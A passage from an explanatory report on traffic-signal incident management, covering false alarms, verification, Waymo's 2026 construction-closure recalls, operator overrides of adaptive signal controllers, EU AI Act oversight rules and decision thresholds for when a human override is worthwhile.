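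If each detected incident set off one alarm, only about one alarm in eight was for a logged incident. Many of the others were still useful. On the first road, 100 of the 181 alarms came from unusually heavy traffic caused by bad weather, football matches and other events. Operators responded to about a quarter of these with a roadside sign message or a radio bulletin.

Evans tried to remove such alarms by including events, holidays and weather in the forecast of normal traffic. On past data from Southampton, this raised the detection rate from 94.4 to 96.7 per cent and cut the false-alert rate from 1.75 to 1.50 per cent. In a live test in Bristol's control room, 75 alerts matched confirmed incidents, and operators acted on 49 of them. Most of the operators interviewed wanted to keep the system.

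Evans notes that detection is generally harder on city streets than on motorways, because junctions, signals and varied trips make traffic less predictable. Koorey and colleagues judged in 2014 that automated detection was "generally still not good enough", though better data were improving it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detection program produces mostly false alarms if incidents are rare enough. Suppose a city checks 500 junctions every five minutes. That is 288 checks per junction, or 144,000 in total, each day. Ten real incidents occur and the program catches eight. It also raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong:

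false alarms = 0.001 × 144,000 ≈ 144 a day

share of alarms that are true = 8 / (8 + 144) ≈ 5 per cent

Operators would receive an alarm every nine or ten minutes, and about 19 in 20 would be false. Catching all ten incidents would raise the share of true alarms only to 6.5 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 18,000 checks. A false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent per check would produce more than 2,100 false alarms a day.

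In the RAID trial, detectors produced almost 18 million half-minute readings. RAID raised only one alarm for every 35,000 readings, but most of those alarms still did not match a logged incident.

The share of true alarms can be much higher when the event is common and the equipment measures it directly. In a trial on 13 kilometres of road, a system that detects stationary vehicles raised 59 alerts a day, and 91 per cent of those that reviewers checked against camera footage were correct. But a stationary vehicle does not necessarily mean the road is closed, so operators would still have to find out why it had stopped.

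### Checking an alarm

The Federal Highway Administration points out that loops provide no means of verification, so an operator needs another source. A camera is usually quickest, and RAID could turn one towards the affected road automatically. If no camera can see the road, the operator has to phone someone nearby or send somebody to look.

In the 500-junction example, spending three minutes on each of the 152 daily alarms would take just over seven and a half hours, about one person's full shift. Checking also delays the response to real incidents. If the northbound queue at the burst main is growing by 500 vehicles an hour, a three-minute check adds 25 vehicles to a street that holds 33. How sure an operator needs to be before acting therefore depends partly on how much harm the delay would do.

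An easy way to verify an alarm is to wait for a second one from the same junction. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them from 144 a day to about one a week. However, football traffic that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller. Waiting would also take another five minutes.

A second source of a different kind is more useful. In the example, the odds that an alarm is true are 8 to 144, or 1 to 18. Suppose a navigation-app report from the same street is 50 times as likely during a real incident as during a false alarm. Such a report raises the odds to 50 to 18, a probability of about 74 per cent. Hamilton's alert system applies this principle by combining many live data sources and looking for problems at the same location. It texts staff outside working hours.

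Control rooms that cannot check alarms efficiently may stop using them. Evans cites earlier research showing that many control rooms had disabled or ignored their detection software, mainly because of false alerts and the work of calibrating it.

### What a phone call adds

A police officer at the junction might phone the control room to say that a water main has burst, the eastbound street is closed at the stop line and the water company expects to work until evening. This tells the operator the cause, exact location and likely duration of the closure. The detectors provide none of these, however accurate they are. They might show that eastbound traffic has stopped, but a van blocking the lane for five minutes can look the same at first.

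Closures are a typical source of private information because a person can easily see and describe the most important fact, that the road is closed, while loops detect only the effects on traffic. That fact stays private until somebody records it in a form the controller can use. In most systems, this means an operator has to act on it.

A caller's estimate of how long a closure will last is less reliable than the location or cause they report. The Federal Highway Administration warns that duration is hard to predict, especially at large incidents where several agencies are working, and advises updating the first estimate as work progresses. An operator who is told at 8:10 that a road will be closed "until evening" should ask again later in the morning. Even a poor estimate is useful because it helps the operator distinguish a ten-minute closure from a ten-hour one.

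### Waymo and the freeway closures of 2026

Closures also cause trouble for automated systems with far better sensors than a wire loop. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

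Waymo already knew that its cars could make this mistake. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in July, describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

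Waymo updated the software in June. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let staff give more remote assistance to cars that entered one. Planned closures are scheduled in advance, so the change suggests that the company saw advance notice as part of the solution.

It is less clear what Waymo knew about the Burlingame closure. The official statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) refers to the earlier corrective actions, but neither it nor Waymo's comments in Potter's article establish whether the company had notice of this closure. These accounts also do not establish whether the cars' software recognised the construction zone. Three cars entered the closure, so the first entry evidently did not keep the other two out, although they may have arrived only moments apart.

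Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports other warnings around that time: eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles and kept them off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

The second recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had received the directions, but its software also needed to keep acting on them while the officer was out of sight.

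## What operators can change, who may do it, and how control returns to the algorithm

An operator who has confirmed that the eastbound street is closed can respond in several ways, from correcting one figure in the controller's model to sending someone to run the signals by hand. Smaller interventions leave most decisions to the algorithm, which keeps responding to traffic the operator isn't watching. Larger ones make the signals more predictable, but there is more to undo afterwards.

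| Intervention | What the person sets | What the algorithm still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | Which lanes are open, which detectors count | All timings |
| Change a limit | The longest or shortest green, or whether a phase runs | Timings within the limits |
| Hold a phase | How long the current green lasts | Everything after the hold, and other junctions throughout |
| Hold traffic back upstream | Where queues should wait | Usually when to hold traffic, and how much |
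| Run a response plan | A prepared set of changes | Whatever the plan leaves free |
| Switch to a fallback plan | The stored plan for a group of signals | Nothing in that group |
| Control by hand at the cabinet | Each change of phase | Nothing at that junction |

Few products offer every option. Many of these options appear in the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publication *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* (2012), which provides sample requirements that road agencies can copy into a contract for an adaptive system. These requirements bind a supplier only if an agency adopts them.

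### Correcting inputs and changing limits

Under max-pressure control, correcting the eastbound saturation flow to zero solves most of the problem, because the stationary queue then produces no pressure and northbound traffic gets the green whenever its own pressure is positive. The correction also helps model predictive control, because the model no longer predicts that eastbound vehicles will leave.

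The same correction could backfire in a system that equalises saturation, such as SCOOT. There, saturation flow is on the bottom of the fraction. If an operator halved the eastbound figure to 900, the degree of saturation would double:

700 / (900 × 43 / 90) ≈ 163 per cent

The controller would respond with more eastbound green. This is sensible on a half-blocked street, where extra green still lets vehicles through. But as the saturation flow approaches zero, the degree of saturation rises without limit, and the closed street would get the maximum green allowed. In such a system, the operator should remove the approach from the calculation or set its demand to zero. The formula has no safeguard against this error, though a real product may.

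Excluding a detector needs similar care. Under FHWA's sample wording, an agency can choose which detectors the system uses to adapt, which helps if the burst has broken a loop. However, one option for a failed detector is to use its stored historical data, which on a closed street has the same drawback as in SCOOT.

Changing a limit is often simpler. The model requirements let users set a minimum and maximum length for each phase, and the system must stay within them. At the burst main, the operator could lower the eastbound maximum from 55 seconds to 15, which is also the minimum. The algorithm would still choose the cycle length and coordinate the junction with its neighbours.

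The operator could also omit the eastbound phase. FHWA's options include omitting a phase on a schedule, in response to measured traffic or an external signal, or when a queue forms at a chosen location. The agency can specify which phase receives the unused time. But pedestrians cross the northbound street during the eastbound phase, while northbound drivers wait at red. Without that phase, pedestrians might never get a signal to cross. This is a good reason to keep a short eastbound green even though no driver can use it.

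Some changes give the algorithm more freedom. COSMOS was a European project of the late 1990s on managing congestion with traffic signals. *COSMOS*, by Wood, Bielefeldt and colleagues, describes an experimental version of SCOOT in London that let operators raise the usual 4-second limit on changes to splits and offsets. They could do this at individual junctions around an incident, where diverted drivers make traffic more variable. They could also set a minimum or maximum cycle length and have SCOOT move to it at once instead of gradually.

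Larger steps would probably help at the junctions that receive diverted traffic. At the burst main, they would make SCOOT adjust the signals faster in response to its measurements, even if that meant giving the closed street more green time.

In SCATS, engineers can automate some limits in advance through variation routines, which test for a condition and change the junction's operation when they find it. Koorey and colleagues describe one called VR83, designed for streets where a queue ahead prevents drivers from using their green. It compares the maximum possible flow with the observed flow and can cap the degree of saturation that SCATS uses to allocate green.

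VR83, like the Unusual Congestion Monitor, could help at the burst main only if the first driver stopped on the detector loop. A cap would then let SCATS give the wasted green time to northbound traffic before anyone phoned.

### Holding a phase and holding traffic back

Holding a phase extends the current green until a person or a preset condition ends it. Hamilton's SCATS (2026) presentation describes a simple version for buses. The system uses a bus's GPS position to hold the right-turn phase until the bus has crossed the stop line, without skipping any other phase. This halves the delay for buses that receive priority. The city considers it suitable only for junctions that are not coordinated with their neighbours and where buses are more than five minutes apart.

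At the burst main, an operator could hold the northbound green to clear a queue about to spill back. A full street holds 33 vehicles, which need 66 seconds to discharge. Once the hold ended, the algorithm would return to its own split and the queue could fill the street again within four minutes, so an operator who relied on holds would have little time for anything else.

Gating holds traffic further upstream, at a junction with more room for a queue. According to FHWA's guidance, this can mean keeping drivers at a red signal even when no other movement needs the green. SCOOT can gate traffic at distant junctions to protect a chosen bottleneck. Wood and colleagues report that this prevented a one-way system in Kingston, south-west London, from locking up. In Southampton, it limited the private traffic joining a main road so that buses could move freely. The COSMOS team extended the method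 to spread the restraint along a route, because a single gate concentrates delay and pollution in one place.

Gating mainly delays spillback. Suppose the northbound queue is growing by 500 vehicles an hour and a street further south has 600 metres of free space in one lane. That is room for 100 vehicles, enough to delay spillback by 12 minutes. The total queue would be just as long, but it would not yet block a junction.

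### Response plans, fallback plans and hand control

In SCATS, a response plan can be an action list, a prepared set of changes to cycle length, splits or the links between junctions. Operators can run a list by hand or schedule it, and a variation routine can also start it. A list for the burst main might cap the eastbound green, lengthen the northbound green at the next two junctions and link those junctions so that traffic leaving the first meets a green at the second. SCATS would continue to set everything the list did not fix.

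Someone must already have written an incident plan that roughly fits the closure. Koorey and colleagues warn that a large, complex network may need many such plans, because a treatment that works in one situation may be much less effective in another.

The COSMOS team tried to make this manageable by assembling responses from standard parts. It defined three broad strategies: avoiding congestion, reducing it, and shifting it to a place where it does less harm. Five tactics put the strategies into practice:

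- gating the entry to a critical area
- opening an exit so that traffic can leave faster
- keeping a queue from blocking the street that crosses it
- giving priority to a stream that can use its green
- making full use of the exit capacity on short streets

The tactics use twelve tools, such as a longer green downstream, a shorter green upstream or a different cycle length. A decision tree sorts problems into twenty scenarios, ten of them for streets with an incident. Each response combines one tactic with up to four tools.

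The team decided early on to work within the rules of each city's existing controller instead of overriding it, so SCOOT would keep optimising even during a large response. The 1998 paper describes the design but predates the planned trials in London, Turin and Piraeus, so it has no evidence of how well the responses worked. The software could detect an incident on a street much more easily than it could locate it along the street, which was a practical obstacle because a blockage at the stop line needs a different response from one far behind it.

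Switching to a fallback plan stops adaptation. FHWA's model requirements include one command to do this for a group of signals and another to do it for adaptive operation as a whole. The system must also operate non-adaptively if its equipment fails, and an agency can add other triggers, such as too many failed detectors or a lost communications link. FHWA's guidance suggests keeping useful features of the older system as a backup, including vehicle-actuated greens on side streets. Detectors could then still shorten a green, but the system would not recalculate the plan.

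A general fallback plan works better for a malfunctioning controller than for a closed street. At the burst main, the northbound queue would keep growing under the plan's normal weekday split, whereas capping the eastbound green would stop the growth. The plan would also remove adaptive control from every other junction in the group because of a problem at one.

Hand control is the most drastic intervention. An officer or engineer opens a panel on the roadside cabinet and uses a button or switch to end each phase. This works without a link to the control room, and although the person may time the phases badly, they can see the hazard, such as a hole in the road. Nearby adaptive signals would keep responding to traffic arriving from the junction.

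### What no operator can override

While the signals are working normally, some protections apply whoever is in control. The first is the minimum green, which gives waiting drivers time to react and pedestrians time to cross. At the example junction the minimum is 15 seconds, because the walk signal lasts 7 seconds and someone who steps off at the last moment, walking at 1 metre a second, needs another 8 to cross the 8-metre road. If an operator enters 5 seconds, the controller should still give 15.

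Operators also cannot override clearance times, the yellow and all-red intervals between greens. When an officer presses the button to change phase, the controller runs these intervals before showing the next green.

The last protection is separate hardware, usually called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It checks the electrical supply to the lamps against a list of signals that may be green together. If the eastbound and northbound greens are on together for more than about half a second, an American unit switches the junction to flashing signals, while equipment elsewhere may turn the signals off. Because the monitor checks the lamp circuits directly, it can catch a dangerous combination whether the cause is faulty software, a wiring fault or a person's mistake.

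Engineers with the right access can change minimum greens and clearance times, but they do so during retiming, with checks, and not during an incident. These protections prevent collisions caused by conflicting signals, but they don't stop an operator from choosing a legal but very poor split.

Switching the lamps off removes these protections. Hamilton lets road crews do this from their phones, partly because it considers them best placed to choose a safe moment. The city controls the hours when each link works, and crews can see the signals' live status on their phones.

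### Handing control back

An override can end when a person cancels it, when a timer runs out or when detectors show that it is no longer needed. Fire engines and trains can force the signals to a particular phase, and under FHWA's model requirements, adaptive control resumes as soon as that phase ends. The sample wording for a manual stop has the system operate non-adaptively on a user's command but sets no limit on how long that lasts.

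If operators forget to remove an override, one extra hour can cancel most of the time it saved in one useful hour. Suppose the eastbound street reopens with the 15-second cap still in place, and traffic returns to its normal morning level. Eastbound demand is 700 vehicles an hour but capacity is only 300, so the queue grows by 400 vehicles an hour and fills the street in five minutes. If nobody diverts, the queue averages 200 vehicles over the first hour, which adds about 200 vehicle-hours of delay. During the closure, the cap saved at most about 250 vehicle-hours in its first hour, compared with a queue-driven controller that stayed at its limit.

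This mistake is easy to miss because every signal is working. The loops show a long eastbound queue, but the operator has seen one since the morning, and a colleague who starts at two o'clock may not know about the cap.

An expiry timer returns control to the algorithm if nobody acts. But if the timer runs out at noon while the street is still closed, the controller may start wasting green time on it again. The timer should therefore alert the operator shortly before it expires and offer a renewal. A ten-hour closure with a two-hour timer would need four renewals, and the operator could ask the water company for a new estimate at each one.

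Detectors can also indicate when to end an override, as long as the override still lets traffic reach them. With 15 seconds of eastbound green, up to 300 vehicles an hour can get through once the street reopens, and the loop beyond the junction will count them. If the operator has omitted the eastbound phase, that loop will register no eastbound traffic whether the street is open or closed. Keeping the minimum green gives the control room an easy way to check whether the street has reopened, and it also lets pedestrians cross.

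Automatic triggers can also return control too soon. A program in Hamilton chooses among eight SCATS split plans when measured delays pass a threshold, and leaves SCATS to operate normally when delays are low. The program's first version overshot in the evening peak and caused large fluctuations, which the city reduced by making the program respond to trends. At the burst main, an override that ended as soon as the northbound queue shrank might have to start again minutes later. Engineers can reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for starting and ending an override, for instance starting it at ten minutes' delay and ending it only when delay falls below five.

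Even after a well-timed return, the signals need time to get back into step with their neighbours. Suppose a junction with a 90-second cycle must move its offset by 45 seconds, and the controller may lengthen each cycle by no more than 18 seconds. The change takes three cycles of 108, 108 and 99 seconds, or just over five minutes. Until it is complete, drivers arriving in groups from the previous signal may meet red. If starting and ending the override both require such a change, the junction spends more than ten minutes out of step. A five-minute override that changes offsets is therefore rarely worthwhile.

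The splits also take time to return to normal. If SCOOT resumed from a 15-second eastbound green and moved up to 4 seconds at a time, returning to 43 seconds would take at least seven decisions. An operator can shorten this by restoring the normal split before returning control to SCOOT. FHWA's sample list of events to log includes the start and end of every transition to a new plan, so an agency that adopts it can measure how long the transitions after its overrides last.

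### Who may override

In practice, access rights in the software determine who can do what. FHWA has agencies write a security policy for their adaptive system and lists manual override as a subject the policy can cover. The policy can also divide access by signal group, equipment type and jurisdiction. Possible access points include the control centre, the roadside cabinet, maintenance vehicles, another agency's centre and the internet. A city could, for example, let every operator cap the length of a phase but require a supervisor to switch a whole district to a fallback plan.

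Accountability also depends on records. The model requirements call for a log of all signal changes the system directs, including events caused by outside inputs and the actual values of settings that users can adjust. An engineer could use this log to reconstruct what the controller did on the morning of the burst. But the wording covers changes the system directs, so an agency that also wants the operator's name, reason and expected end time should ask for them explicitly.

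All of this assumes that the people who can override work for the road authority or have its permission. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes giving residents a formal role too. The proposal covers traffic signals, electricity supply and heating in public buildings, and has three levels:

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
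| 2 | Designated municipal official | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality pass agreed thresholds | 72 hours |
| 3 | Standing civic board with community members | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident could file a request, but only the official or the board could approve a pause at the two higher levels. The city could use only fallback plans that it had tested. Each override would produce a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report afterwards.

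Mushkani simulated the proposal on a grid of 16 signalised junctions. An adaptive controller that favoured traffic flow ran the signals until the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passed 60 seconds or buses became too irregular. The system then switched to fixed timings that gave pedestrians a walk signal in every cycle and gave buses priority.

| Measure | Adaptive control alone | With Right-to-Override |
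|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Mean deviation from planned bus intervals | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

Pedestrians saved 48.2 seconds on average, and each vehicle lost 6.0 seconds. With one person in each vehicle, total delay would fall as long as there were fewer than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. Counting bus passengers would make the result more favourable.

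The data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any city. The simulation switched to the fallback automatically when a measure crossed its threshold, so it tested a pedestrian-friendly plan against a controller that neglected pedestrians. It did not test the judgement of an engineer, official or civic board. A city might get much of the same gain by building a maximum pedestrian wait into the controller.

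The proposal suits lasting unfairness better than a sudden incident like a burst main. A Level 1 pause that began at 8:15 would expire at 12:15, hours before the repair was due to finish. Level 2 would apply only if one of the agreed measures had passed its threshold. The tested fallback for traffic is a fixed plan that serves every phase, so the closed street would still get a green light. For this closure, a duty engineer would do better to keep adaptive control and cap one phase.

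### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

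Article 14 also requires that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt its operation with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For traffic signals, a tested fallback plan would be a more plausible safe state than unlit signals. The article does not set expiry times for overrides or specify how control should return to the algorithm. Mushkani points out that neither the Act nor comparable rules elsewhere fully specify who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a system.

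These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Annex III of the Act includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

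It is unclear whether adaptive signal control counts as high-risk. A system that only moves seconds of green between streets to reduce delay looks like performance optimisation, especially if separate hardware prevents conflicting greens and the roadside controller enforces all minimum times. An AI system that decided how long pedestrians needed to clear a crossing would be much more likely to count as high-risk. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of an Annex III system in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, but does not draw this distinction. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation before the July amendment. The Act may not cover some older adaptive systems, because it excludes software that only carries out rules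 written by people.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the amendment delayed the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which would include most city traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

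## When an override is worth making

An operator considering capping the eastbound green is seldom certain that the street is closed. The alarm may be false, or a caller may have named the wrong street. Waiting for proof lets the northbound queue grow, but acting on a false report takes green time from a street that needs it. How sure the operator should be depends on how these two losses compare.

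### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the closure is real, B the delay that the override saves if it is, and C the delay that the override causes if the street is in fact open. Both are in vehicle-hours, relative to what the controller would have done alone. On average the operator gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so the override is worth making when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

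p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken override does as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the override is correct. If it does only a quarter as much harm, anything above 20 per cent is enough.

Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who is not ill. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H / (B + H), the formula above with a different letter. They also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. For a closure, p has to be the chance that the street is closed, not the chance that a long queue will form, because B already includes the queue.

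### Thirty minutes at the burst main

Suppose the street stays closed for 30 minutes. As before, 1,000 vehicles an hour arrive northbound. At its limit, the queue-driven controller lets 500 an hour through, so the queue grows by 500 an hour. The override lets 1,300 an hour through, so the queue shrinks by 300 an hour. Delay in vehicle-hours is the average length of the queue multiplied by the time it lasts. The benefit below counts only northbound delay during the closure.

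Without an override, the queue grows from 0 to 250 vehicles over half an hour. It averages 125 vehicles, for a total of 62.5 vehicle-hours.

If the operator overrides after 10 minutes, the queue has reached 83 vehicles and caused 6.9 vehicle-hours of delay. It then takes almost 17 minutes to clear, which adds 11.6 vehicle-hours. The total delay is 18.5 vehicle-hours, so the override saves 44 vehicle-hours.

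If the operator overrides after 20 minutes, the queue has reached 167 vehicles and the delay so far is 27.8 vehicle-hours. In the remaining 10 minutes the queue falls only to 117, adding 23.6 vehicle-hours. The total delay is 51.4 vehicle-hours, so the override saves 11, a quarter of what it would have saved ten minutes earlier.

If the street was open all along, the eastbound queue grows by 400 vehicles an hour, as with the forgotten cap. An operator who notices after 10 minutes has created a queue of 67 vehicles and 5.6 vehicle-hours of delay. Raising the eastbound green to its 55-second maximum gives a capacity of 1,100 vehicles an hour, 400 more than demand, which clears the queue in another 10 minutes and adds another 5.6 vehicle-hours. The mistake causes about 11 vehicle-hours of delay in total. If nobody notices for 30 minutes, the queue reaches 200 vehicles, with 50 vehicle-hours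 of delay while it builds and 50 more while it clears.

| Override | Saved if the street is closed (B) | Lost if it is open (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes, checked within 10 more | 44 | 11 | 0.20 |
| After 20 minutes, checked within 10 more | 11 | 11 | 0.50 |
| After 10 minutes, unchecked for 30 | 44 | 100 | 0.69 |
| After 20 minutes, unchecked for 30 | 11 | 100 | 0.90 |

An operator who acts early can therefore rely on fairly weak evidence if they check the result soon, but needs to be more than two-thirds sure if they leave the change in place unchecked. Checking matters so much because delay grows with the square of time, so a mistake that lasts three times as long causes nine times as much delay. Being able to undo the change quickly matters for the same reason, since a check is of little use if the reversal takes half an hour.

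In the earlier example of a city with 500 junctions, a detector alarm alone had about a 5 per cent chance of being true, which is below every threshold in the table. A navigation-app report from the same street raised that chance to 74 per cent, enough to meet every threshold except the one in the last row.

These thresholds are rough. The benefit leaves out the northbound queue that remains when the street reopens, which is 250 vehicles without an override, 117 with the late override and none with the early one. Counting this queue would lower the thresholds, especially for the late override. Giving eastbound traffic extra green after a mistake would raise them, because it would create a northbound queue that adds about 2 vehicle-hours to the short mistake and 21 to the long one.

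B also depends on what the controller would have done without the override. If the controller would have kept the normal split, the early override would save 26 vehicle-hours instead of 44, and the threshold would rise to 0.30. If SCATS had already cut the eastbound green because the first driver stopped short of the loop, an override would save almost nothing and would hardly be justified even if the closure were certain.

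The same arithmetic applies to a month of reports. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare people and machines by their rates of missed failures and false alarms, the harm each error does, and how often failures occur. Suppose 100 reports arrive and 20 are true. Overriding for all 100, early and with a quick check, saves about 880 vehicle-hours and wastes about 890. An operator who acts on 18 of the true reports and 8 of the false ones saves about 700 vehicle-hours net, so at this mix almost all the value comes from telling true reports from false ones.

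### Transition costs and the operator's time

Some costs arise whether or not the closure is real. The signals may lose coordination with their neighbours while they change, and the operator has to spend time on the override. If K is the sum of these costs in vehicle-hours, the override is worth making when pB − (1 − p)C − K is positive, or

p > (C + K) / (B + C)

If the transition adds 3 vehicle-hours of delay and the operator's time counts as 1 more, K is 4. The threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.27 for the early override that is soon checked, and from 0.50 to 0.68 for the late one. K raises the threshold most for overrides that have little to gain. When K exceeds B, the override isn't worth making even if the operator is certain.

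A simulation can estimate the disruption from a transition, but the value of the operator's time depends on what else they could be doing. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period and learns the gain from each opportunity as it comes up. The best policy in this model is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later.

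In the simplest version, with one override and two periods, the value of saving the override is the expected gain from using it in the second period. Suppose an operator near the end of a shift has time for one more incident, and there is an even chance of a later one in which an override would save 60 vehicle-hours. Keeping the time free is then worth 30 vehicle-hours. The operator should override now for a confirmed closure if doing so would save 44 vehicle-hours, but should wait if it would save only 11.

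Pokharel and colleagues also prove that multiplying all gains by the same factor leaves the best rate of overriding unchanged. The best rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. It is better to wait for the largest gains when most are modest and a few are enormous, and to override early and routinely when gains are all much alike.

Gains from signal overrides are probably uneven. Most would save a few vehicle-hours, but one that prevents spillback across a district could save hundreds. The model fits a control room only loosely, though. Its main example is transitional housing for homeless people, where a place given to one household can't go to another. An operator is free again once the incident is under control, so holding back from an override makes sense mostly when incidents overlap, as in a storm.

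### Checking before or after

A doctor can often order a test before deciding on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

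An operator at the 10-minute mark has a similar choice. Suppose a camera check takes 3 minutes and always gives the right answer, with the same transition cost and value of time as before. Checking first means that a justified override starts at 13 minutes and saves 32 vehicle-hours instead of 44. Overriding first and checking while the change runs keeps the full 44, but a false alarm then costs 1 vehicle-hour for three minutes of misplaced green, plus the transition. The expected savings are:

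check first: 32p − 3p − 1

override, then check at once: 44p − (1 − p) − 3 − 1

Checking first is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.03, and overriding first is better than checking first once p exceeds 0.25. The operator should therefore check the camera before changing the signals for the lone alarm, where p is 0.05, but override immediately and check the camera afterwards for the alarm with a matching app report.

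The second option exists because a green split, unlike surgery, is easy to undo. It also depends on having a camera nearby. Without one, someone has to drive to the junction, so a mistaken override runs for much longer and the case for waiting is stronger.

### Meehl's broken leg

The threshold rule takes p as given, but people may be bad at estimating it. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by the psychologist Paul Meehl, raised this problem in 1954 by comparing experts' judgements with simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the best-known example from Meehl's book. A statistical table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should ignore the table and put the chance of his going close to zero.

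The broken leg justifies departing from the formula because it is rare, decisive and missing from the formula. A burst main is the same in all three respects. The controller's saturation flow for the eastbound street describes almost every morning well, but on the morning of the burst it is wrong by 1,800 vehicles an hour.

Meehl warned that people too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the prediction. An expert who says "this one is different" may be reacting to a detail that is unrelated to the outcome, and feeling sure is not evidence of being right. Meehl proposed counting how often such experts are right when they depart from the actuarial table, and ignoring them if the table does better.

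In 2000, William Grove's team reviewed 136 comparisons between experts and formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly better in 46 per cent of them and about equal in 48 per cent, while the experts did better in only about 6 per cent. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who point out that in almost all the studies where the experts did better, "the clinicians received more data than the mechanical prediction". This supports both Meehl's general scepticism about expert judgement and his broken-leg exception, because the experts tended to do better when they had information the formula lacked.

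Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the contest favours formulas from the start, because it scores both sides on their average over cases described by the same fixed data. Suppose a given set of detector readings comes from a closed street 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who has only the readings must give every such case the same probability f. Under a common measure, the squared error, the average score is

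0.05 × (1 − f)² + 0.95 × f²

The lowest possible value is 0.0475, at f = 0.05. The best forecast is the past rate, which a formula can compute more reliably than a person. But an operator who has spoken to the water company knows which streets are closed and could score zero. Meehl's result concerns people and formulas working from the same data, and this operator has information the formula lacks.

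Recht also argues that formulas go stale as the world changes. Some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. A saturation flow goes out of date in the same way if an engineer entered it before the street got a bus stop. Recht adds that people may care about benefits that the score leaves out, but this defends operators only if the city shares their idea of a benefit.

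Meehl's remedy works well with the threshold rule because an operator's success rate estimates p for the cases in which that operator chooses to act, and can be compared directly with C / (B + C). Suppose 6 of an operator's last 20 overrides were for real closures. If all 20 were early and soon checked, they saved about 108 vehicle-hours on balance, even though most were mistaken, because the success rate of 0.30 is above the threshold of 0.20. If they were late, they lost about 89 vehicle-hours. Twenty cases are too few for a firm verdict, as the operator's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 per cent.

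McAfee and Brynjolfsson likewise advise companies to compare the results of human overrides with the algorithm's, because they expect most people to override too quickly. This comparison is harder for signals than for forecasts, because an agency can find out later whether a street was closed but can only simulate what the delay would have been without the override.

### Testing for private information

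Operators with a low success rate may have good information but use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test to distinguish this from having no useful information. The test checks whether an expert's judgements predict outcomes among cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart.

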